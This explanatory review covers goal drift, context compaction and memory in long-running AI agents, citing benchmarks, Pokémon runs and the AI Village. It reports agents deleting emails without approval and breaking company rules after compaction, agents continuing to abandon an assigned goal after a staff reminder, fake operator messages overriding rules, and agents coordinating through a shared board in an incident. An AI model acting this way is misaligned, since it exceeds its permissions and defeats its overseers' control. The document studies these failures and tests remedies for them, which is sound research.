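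The emergency-room test also shows that keeping to a goal is not always good. The agent was instructed to put insured patients first, and the pressure to drift from that goal came from critically ill patients dying in the queue. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to hold a goal for long currently limits some risks, such as sustained deception.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily broke instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to compromise those values. Comments in the code were enough to pressure the agents. Violations tended to increase over time, so an agent that follows its instructions at first may later stop following them.

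### Rules that disappear in a summary

Compaction usually preserves the goal but often loses the conditions attached to it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that had to rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation. The instructions contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary was missing an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth was missing 1.93, even though the prompt for writing summaries included an instruction to keep constraints.

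GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51. If the models that lose more rules also compact more often, part of the increase over a run may reflect the mix of models.

The benchmark scores gave little sign of this loss. For the two models with windows of about a million tokens, compacting earlier or later did not clearly affect performance. An agent can use the files on disk to work out what it is building, but those files don't contain the instruction to stay off the internet. Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6 percent of the users' requirements for features, compared with 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of instructions about what to leave alone.

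An agent that loses a rule doesn't always break it. In the program-building test, cheating began before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't have caused it to start. Two other experiments connect the loss of rules to later behavior more directly.

The email example above comes from *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was asked to review an inbox and not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a message told it to continue but didn't approve any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8 percent), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37 percent).

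Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, a long stretch of harmless work, and then a request that would break the rule. One rule barred emails to anyone outside the company. Each percentage in the table is based on 27 runs.

| Model | Broke the rule with it in view | After one compaction | With no rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
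| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Violations depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it. On a set of company rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 percent of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53 percent when it used DeepSeek's. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for prohibitions that models largely follow anyway, such as not deleting a production database. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, and raising the limit from 15 words to 300 reduced violations from 28 to 7 percent.

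Reviewing notes between sessions can cause a similar loss. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes "authority collapse", in which a rewritten memory keeps a claim but loses the limits on its use. For example, "refund this customer if the manager agrees" might become "refund this customer". The problem appeared in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

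The same review suggests that agents lose constraints because the context is rewritten, not because it is shortened. It cites a comparison in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarizing them. But Salle and colleagues note that both methods kept the original instructions, so neither could have lost a rule. In Chen's tests, cutting off the oldest text was the worst method, with violations in 38 percent of runs, while a method that always kept the first message had none. Keeping the text that contains the rule seems to matter more than how the harness shortens the rest.

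### When Opus 4.7 left the dungeon

An agent can switch tasks without losing sight of its goal. Claude Opus 4.7, which finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, often left a dungeon when it ran into difficulty and worked on another part of the game. This helped it avoid the very long loops of earlier models. In Silph Co., for instance, it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt and couldn't work out how to use the Card Key. It gave up, did something else and solved the problem when it came back.

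The same habit wasted time in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave. Opus 4.7 left to fetch Flash, a move that lights the cave for human players, even though the harness already marked the squares it could walk on. According to one viewer, the model was having no more trouble there than earlier models had, and would have done better to keep going.

Luck may have limited the damage near the end of the game, because none of the agent's creatures could learn Dig, a move that takes the player straight out of a cave. The agent eventually threw away the item that teaches Dig to make room for others. Leaving the final cave would probably have reset its boulder puzzles, so an agent with Dig could have repeatedly lost its progress by leaving before it solved them.

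An agent that sometimes leaves a dungeon too early can still finish far sooner than one that never leaves. Suppose leaving and returning takes 400 steps. Leaving is a poor choice if the agent would have solved the puzzle in another 100, but the 112,000 steps that Opus 4.5 spent in the mansion would have covered 280 such detours. Each detour would waste fewer steps if the agent noted what it had tried and what would make a return worthwhile.

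### Weeks in the AI Village

Agents in the AI Village have no game to bring them back to the main task. The research initiative AI Digest runs the project, which gives each agent a computer, a memory and access to a group chat. From April to December 2025, the project gave 19 models 16 open-ended goals, most of which lasted one to four weeks. It has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

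Agents often lost sight of the main goal while working on subgoals. AI Digest's timeline, which uses summaries written by a Claude model and may contain errors, describes agents that spent two weeks documenting a benchmark before staff told them to take it. For another goal, they designed an experiment on how an AI's personality affects people's trust. They recruited 39 participants, then discovered they had never set up the conditions they meant to compare.

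In September 2025, the agents abandoned a goal more openly. AI Digest recounts that they were supposed to spend a week debating one another, but after ten debates they turned to cataloguing supposed faults in their computers. A staff member had already restated the goal and told them that nearly all such faults were their own mistakes. The agents carried on, and found that they couldn't reproduce 48 percent of the faults. They can't simply have forgotten the goal, since the staff member had reminded them of it.

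Their memories may have helped the idea persist. During an earlier contest to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded one interface error after another and came to expect that its next misclick would also be a bug. The AI Village's organizers don't know whether a fresh copy would have done the same, because they run only one copy of each model.

Later models stayed on task longer. OpenAI's o3 regularly left its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, and GPT-5 did the same for weeks, but GPT-5.2 had not done this by the end of the year. The organizers say that even the later agents often became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks.

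### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have tested some remedies for these failures much more directly than others.

| Remedy | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protected list of rules | Chen's seven models | Violations fell from 30% to 0% |
| Restating the rule | The inbox experiment | Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100 |
| Explicit completion criteria | More precise instructions in the trading test | A clear benefit for GPT-5-mini, little for most others |
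| Outside reviewer | The reminder system by Wu and colleagues | 2 to 8 percentage points more tasks solved |

A protected list works because the harness adds the rules back after every compaction, regardless of what the summary contains. In Chen's version, this took about 47 tokens and did not make the agents too cautious, since they still completed 99 percent of permitted actions. Wang and colleagues used a small model to collect rules from the user's messages automatically. On test questions with two options each, agents chose the permitted option 93 to 96 percent of the time with this list, compared with about 54 percent, close to chance, without it.

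The list has to be given to the model directly, so that the agent doesn't need to look for it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where it was, but task scores did not improve, and one model's fell. Later messages can also override the list. When a fake operator message cancelled the rules, agents broke them in 17 percent of Chen's runs, or 10 percent when a label stated that conversation could not override them.

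Restating a rule is simpler, and a harness that starts every session with the original prompt does it automatically. Restating the rule worked less well in the inbox experiment, perhaps because some summaries had already changed the task to deleting emails, so the agent received conflicting instructions. In the AI Village, a reminder failed during the debate week. AI Digest (2025) describes a December reminder that got agents to stop cataloguing bugs and start building useful tools, but they were free to choose their own goals that week.

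*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task as a desired end state with a checkable test of completion. Such a test can show that a subgoal has displaced the original goal, or that a coding agent has declared a half-built app finished. It won't reveal that the agent broke a rule along the way unless the rule is part of the test. In the trading test, the more precise instructions stated that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to be used for the goal. Some of the apparent drift had therefore been uncertainty about what the goal required.

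An outside reviewer could in principle catch all four failures, but the test by Wu and colleagues measured completed tasks and did not count drift separately. The takeover experiments suggest that the reviewer should judge the work against the user's original request, because a model that relies on the agent's own record may drift in the same way.

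## Whether stronger models remove these failures

Newer models have often stuck to their goals where the 2024 models drifted, and they have also kept better notes and spent less time in loops. The longest public record of this progress comes from *Pokémon Red*, which Claude models have been attempting since February 2025. The harness changed over the same period, so the progress is not due to the models alone.

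### From three badges to the end of the game

| Model | Furthest point | Steps | Where it stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Three badges | About 35,000 | Mt. Moon and Cerulean City |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Eight badges, then Victory Road | More than 230,000 | Silph Co., the mansion, Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Victory Road | About 30,000 to get there, then months inside | Victory Road |
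| Claude Opus 4.7 | End of the game, in May 2026 | Not comparable, because a step could hold more button presses | Briefly in several places |

The badge count for Sonnet 3.7 comes from an early Anthropic demonstration, which *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes as covering a small section of the game. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, also got only three badges.

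Opus 4.5 earned all eight badges, but it spent more than 50,000 steps in Silph Co. and 112,000 in the mansion. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave before the final opponents, in only about 30,000 steps. Even if it had spent all of them in those two buildings, it would have saved 132,000 steps there, about two-thirds of the difference between the runs. Most of the drop in steps therefore came from getting out of long loops sooner.

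In Victory Road, the player must push boulders onto switches in the floor. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many possibilities for that. Opus 4.7 solved all the puzzles and then beat the final opponents after a couple of attempts. Early in the stream, Hershey told Engadget that Claude might beat the game after getting slightly better at a few skills, and that the game would then be less interesting as a benchmark.

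### Vision, notes and loops

Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road, and according to one account of the stream, this was the improvement that won the game. Hershey had added a tool for zooming in on parts of the screen, but the model recognized the switches without it.

Another viewer disagreed that vision had been the main problem. This viewer recalled that Opus 4.6 had noticed that the switch's tile looked odd, but mistook it for an item or a decoration and went back to pushing boulders at random. A child looking for somewhere to push a boulder would probably try the one tile that looks different. On this account, Opus 4.7 improved at least partly because it made better use of what it saw.

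Poor vision may also explain why a model can seem much weaker in a game than in a coding project, where it works mostly with text. A reader of *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* called it one of the big factors.

The models' notes also improved. Opus 4.5 searched the Safari Zone, a large park, methodically and got through in 8,000 steps. It walked past a set of gold teeth that it would need to trade for Strength, the move that pushes boulders. When it realized much later that it needed them, it used its notes to return quickly. Opus 4.7 recorded its solutions to the boulder puzzles well enough to solve each one again several times. After a close loss to the final rival, it remembered to buy healing items before the next attempt.

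Some of Opus 4.7's better memory came from a new tool that let it save screenshots. In Cerulean City, it mistook the Pokémon Center for a shop and walked past it, because the roof was blue, as shop roofs are in later games. When it found the real shop, it looked at its saved screenshot and worked out that the earlier building had been the Center. An earlier harness would have left it with only a written description of that building.

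The evidence on loops is less clear. Opus 4.7 gave up on failing plans sooner than Opus 4.5, though viewers thought it slightly more stubborn than Opus 4.6. In one puzzle, Opus 4.7 took nearly a day to keep pushing a boulder to the left, even though its notes and screenshots both showed a switch in that direction. *On getting unstuck* describes steady improvement in Claude's memory, spatial reasoning and ability to avoid tunnel vision, with some help from tools. It finds no clear moment when Claude went from wandering in caves to winning easily.

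### Gemini, GPT and a vision-only run

Other companies' models finished the game much earlier, with more help. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical version of the game, in May 2025 after 406 hours. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that GPT-5 finished in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier o3.

GPT-5 came out about three months before Opus 4.5, yet it finished the game in fewer steps than Opus 4.5 took to reach Silph Co. The projects may count steps differently, and the models differ, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the harness. But GPT-5's run does show that a 2025 model with fixed weights could finish the game with enough help from the software around it.

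Gemini's later runs are better evidence that the models themselves improved, because Gemini kept winning as its developer removed help. Around March 2026, a Gemini model finished *Pokémon Blue* without the map, the ready-made helper agents for finding paths and solving boulder puzzles, or the labels showing which squares it could walk on. It could still write its own Python programs to find paths, so it may have rebuilt some of the missing help.

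Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, with a minimal harness that showed it only the screen. Earlier Claude models had needed extra support to make progress. Fable 5 had to work out the game's state from the image, whereas the first public harness had done part of this work for the model.

### Why the runs are hard to compare

Hershey let Opus 4.7 queue more button presses in one step than its predecessors could. If walking down a corridor takes 12 presses, an agent limited to three per step needs four steps, but an agent that can queue all 12 needs one. One viewer suspected that Opus 4.7 had needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. In other ways, the harness gave Opus 4.7 less help than earlier models had received.

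The models' training data also included so many walkthroughs that they could recall the rough locations of exits and important items. The first Gemini run got past Cerulean City partly because the model could recall that a tree on the east side blocks the way out. An agent with this knowledge has less to record in its notes, so its progress is a poor measure of how well it learns from playing.

*The Brave Wanderer*, part of a hobbyist's series of experiments, tries to isolate the effect of memorized walkthroughs. In *Pokémon FireRed*, Fable 5 had written down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game showed it. The hobbyist attributed half of the model's fluent play to memorized walkthroughs. For comparison, the same model then played 2,000 turns of *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition* in the same harness. This fan-made game dates from January 2026, and the model was unlikely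 to have read about it.

This is a better design than comparing two Claude streams because only the game changes. But the unfamiliar game might be harder, and the model still knows how Pokémon battles work in general. Running several fan-made games, each with and without notes, would separate what the agent learns during play from what it already knew.

### One harness with five models

Karten and colleagues tested models and harnesses more systematically in the PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 competition. In one part, an agent had to play *Pokémon Emerald* up to its first gym leader, passing 15 milestones. The researchers ran five models in one harness, which had a pathfinding tool and separate helper agents for battles, gym puzzles, reflection and checking objectives. They also ran some of the models in ordinary coding harnesses.

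| Player | Time to beat the first gym |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Winning team, using trained neural networks | 40 minutes |
| Average human players | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best team using a language model with a harness | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organizers' harness | 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organizers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

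Without a harness, the models completed almost none of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions and got stuck in conversations. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI supplied a loop and tools, but the agents still made false assumptions about their progress and lost track of where they were in the game. The organizers' harness did much better with the same kinds of model, so harness design mattered.

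The game kept running while a model reasoned, so fast models had an advantage in completion time. Gemini 3 Flash had the best average time but used more actions than the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Completion time in this test is therefore a poor measure of how well a model plans or uses its notes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same harness and task. If runs of *Pokémon Red* vary as much, a model that finishes in 20,000 steps could have needed 60,000 on another attempt. The drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than that, but smaller differences between single runs may be due to chance.

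The competition covered only the start of one game and used models that are no longer the strongest. Fable 5's run suggests that newer models need less specialized support.

### Measuring what an agent learned

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, use a comparison much like the one that Lorica proposes. They run each system on the same series of problems with and without its earlier experience, and calculate the gain as

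*g* = (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/(*r*ₘ − *r*₀)

Here *r*₁ is the average score with experience, *r*₀ is the average without it, and *r*ₘ is the highest score possible. A system that scores 0.4 without experience and 0.7 with it, where the highest possible score is 1, has a gain of 50 percent.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including programming, sales forecasting and poker. The problems in each share something the model can't know from training. In the spectrum task, for example, radio transmitters stop transmitting for long periods, so an agent has to remember the channels it detected in earlier scans. The table shows the average gain when the agent keeps its full history and when it relies on a notepad.

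| Model | Full history | Notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Of the three models tested with both their full history and notes, two learned more from the full history. The larger Claude and Gemini models also learned less than the smaller ones. The difference between the two Claude models could be chance, but the difference between the two Gemini models is less likely to be. A model that is generally better at a task doesn't necessarily learn more from doing it.

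Asawa and colleagues also distinguished between how well a system carried knowledge over when conditions changed and how well it adapted to the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the best at carrying knowledge over but adapted less well. Systems that used their full history adapted faster, though after a change some lost most of what they had learned. Notes are therefore better for keeping lessons, but a system that uses them risks keeping lessons that are no longer true.

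These series had at most 90 problems. Keeping a full history becomes impractical over weeks of work, so its advantage here doesn't settle how a long-running agent should store what it learns.

### Untested guesses and verified rules

The test Anthropic reported in November 2026 used one of these six tasks. In the benchmark's version, an agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database whose table and column names are deliberately obscure. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of them it doesn't need. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

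To learn from an error, the agent has to record it, guess the cause, test the guess, and turn the result into a rule for later questions. Each newer generation of Claude models completed more of this process, according to 机器之心.

| Model | What its notes contained |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Untested guesses, spread over many files |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One reference document that marked which facts it had checked |
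| Claude Sonnet 5 | Answers marked as confirmed after grading, and corrections of wrong ones |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mostly verified rules with the evidence for them, earlier answers and warnings |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Verified rules for answering future questions |

Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole process, so its later sessions had a reason to trust the rules they read.

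The scores in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* show how much the three newest models benefited from memory. The last column shows the gain calculated with the formula, assuming a maximum score of 1.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | About 0.82 | About 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 53% |

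Memory cut Opus 5.5's exploratory queries from about 5.2 per question to 2.4, assuming every answer was correct and Anthropic used the benchmark's scoring. The 5.5 models started from a higher baseline than Opus 5 but reached almost the same score, so they gained less from memory. Opus 5's notes may already have contained nearly everything useful about the database, or the remaining queries may have been unavoidable. Either way, this task shows little improvement in note use after Opus 5.

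A better prompt also accounted for much of the progress. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes and test its guesses closed about 60 percent of its gap with Opus 5, if the scores Lorica gives for Sonnet 4.6 are comparable with the ones above. Newer models did both without being told, so in this case a stronger model made part of the harness unnecessary.

The database task also suits memory particularly well. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 gained 43.6 percent on this task, compared with 23.9 percent on average. On a task about disease outbreaks, even the top-ranked system learned almost nothing, apparently because of misleading correlations in the data. The newer models that Anthropic tested might do better on the outbreak task, but an agent can turn an error into a correct rule unusually easily when a database returns the right answer after every question.

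### A current model that saved nothing useful

Anthropic's advice to let strong models decide what to record doesn't seem to work in every harness. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) tests three agent harnesses with GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. The benchmark, Continual-ARC, consists of small grid puzzles. Each puzzle returns later with a new input, so the agent can reuse the method but not the old answer. A wrong submission or a demonstration uses one point of a 16-point budget, and failing to solve a puzzle uses all 16.

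With the harnesses' standard settings, memory reduced this cost by at most 1.7 percentage points, which is effectively nothing. One harness never created its long-term store in 600 sessions. Another, Hermes Agent, showed the model stored skills on nearly all of 175 returns, but the skills contained only general advice.

The model solved 52 percent of the 46 returns where Hermes Agent retrieved something that named the puzzle, compared with 81 percent of the other 129. It used 72.7 percent of the budget on the first group and 37.8 percent on the second. The named puzzles may have been harder, so the notes didn't necessarily cause the difference. But in another comparison at low effort, the model called its code tool 2.7 times per puzzle with memory on and 15.4 times with it off, which suggests that memory was displacing useful work.

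The results changed when the agent was instructed to keep one runnable program for each puzzle, much as Voyager did. The harnesses then saved 17 to 62 percent of the cost that learning could have avoided. GPT-6 Luna could evidently write reusable solutions before but didn't store them until instructed to. Stronger models may therefore still need instructions about what to keep, especially when a general lesson looks useful but can't solve the next puzzle.

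### Do agents need to learn in the weights?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave an influential argument against relying on notes in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending them away after a mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. Nobody would learn to play by reading the instructions, however good they became. Employees become valuable by building up context, noticing small failures and improving with practice, and Patel thought a text summary would lose much of this outside software engineering.

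In *Thoughts on AI Progress* (December 2025), Patel also noted that AI companies were spending heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. He argued that much of this training would be unnecessary if models were about to learn on the job like people.

The winning entry in the PokéAgent Challenge provides some support for this view. The team had a language model divide the route into subgoals and write a program for each, then trained neural networks to imitate the programs and improved the networks through trial and error. The resulting agent finished in 40 minutes, less than half the time of the best team that relied on a language model during play. But the networks took much less time to choose each action, so the faster finish doesn't show how much better their choices were. They had also learned only one short route, while a language model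 can move to another task without new training.

The opposing view is that many jobs are less like playing the saxophone than Patel's example implies. A database agent can learn from one sentence which column holds the prices. What a shop's agent needs to know about suppliers, orders and promises can also be written down. If models keep getting better at choosing, checking and retrieving such notes, they could do much of this work without changes to their weights. People also forget facts and lose skills, so an agent doesn't need perfect memory to be useful.

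*The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) takes this view further by arguing that agents should store less in advance. The title refers to Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on how general methods that use more computation have tended to beat hand-designed ones. Kumar let agents search their own event logs and reports that this beat specialized memory systems on the major benchmarks. Stronger models got better results from the same logs, and reviewing notes between sessions did not improve their results.

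This seems to conflict with Anthropic's experiment on company files, in which adding a wiki worked better than search alone. The wiki may help only when a collection is too large or scattered for the model to know what to search for. Kumar's approach also makes the agent work out the same conclusion each time it reads the log, which is wasteful if the conclusion took hours to reach. Kumar published on the blog of Hatchery, a software company, and Anthropic sells a product that reviews notes, so an independent comparison would be useful.

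Agents can also use shared text for harmful work. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a July incident had coordinated through a shared message board.

Supporters of better harnesses can accept parts of both arguments. A harness can't give a model the kind of skill a musician gains through practice, but it can make sure the model sees a lesson when it needs it. The Continual-ARC result depended on one instruction about what to store, and Anthropic's office shop improved after it got better tools and procedures along with newer models. As models take over more of these functions, the best harness may become simpler, as it did for Fable 5.

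Training can also make a model better at using notes without putting the notes' contents into its weights. In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram, a company that works on AI memory, gave models a fixed set of good notes and trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Their accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and they beat leading models that had the same notes. The trained models learned which notes to read and when to check the original sources instead.

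Engram reports that the gains lasted when the notes changed, so the models hadn't merely memorized the answers. This suggests keeping the general skill of using notes in the weights and the facts, which can change from week to week, in files. That arrangement would not help an agent whose notes are poor, and somebody would still have to train the model before it starts the job.

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

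Progress in mathematics weakens the idea that an AI system must learn like an employee before it can do expert work. It is weaker evidence on whether notes can replace months of experience in a shop or an office. A proof checker can flag a wrong step within moments, and the agent can try again while the attempt is still in its context window. An agent managing a shop rarely gets feedback that quickly. For example, Luna's forgotten attendance policy went unused for months.
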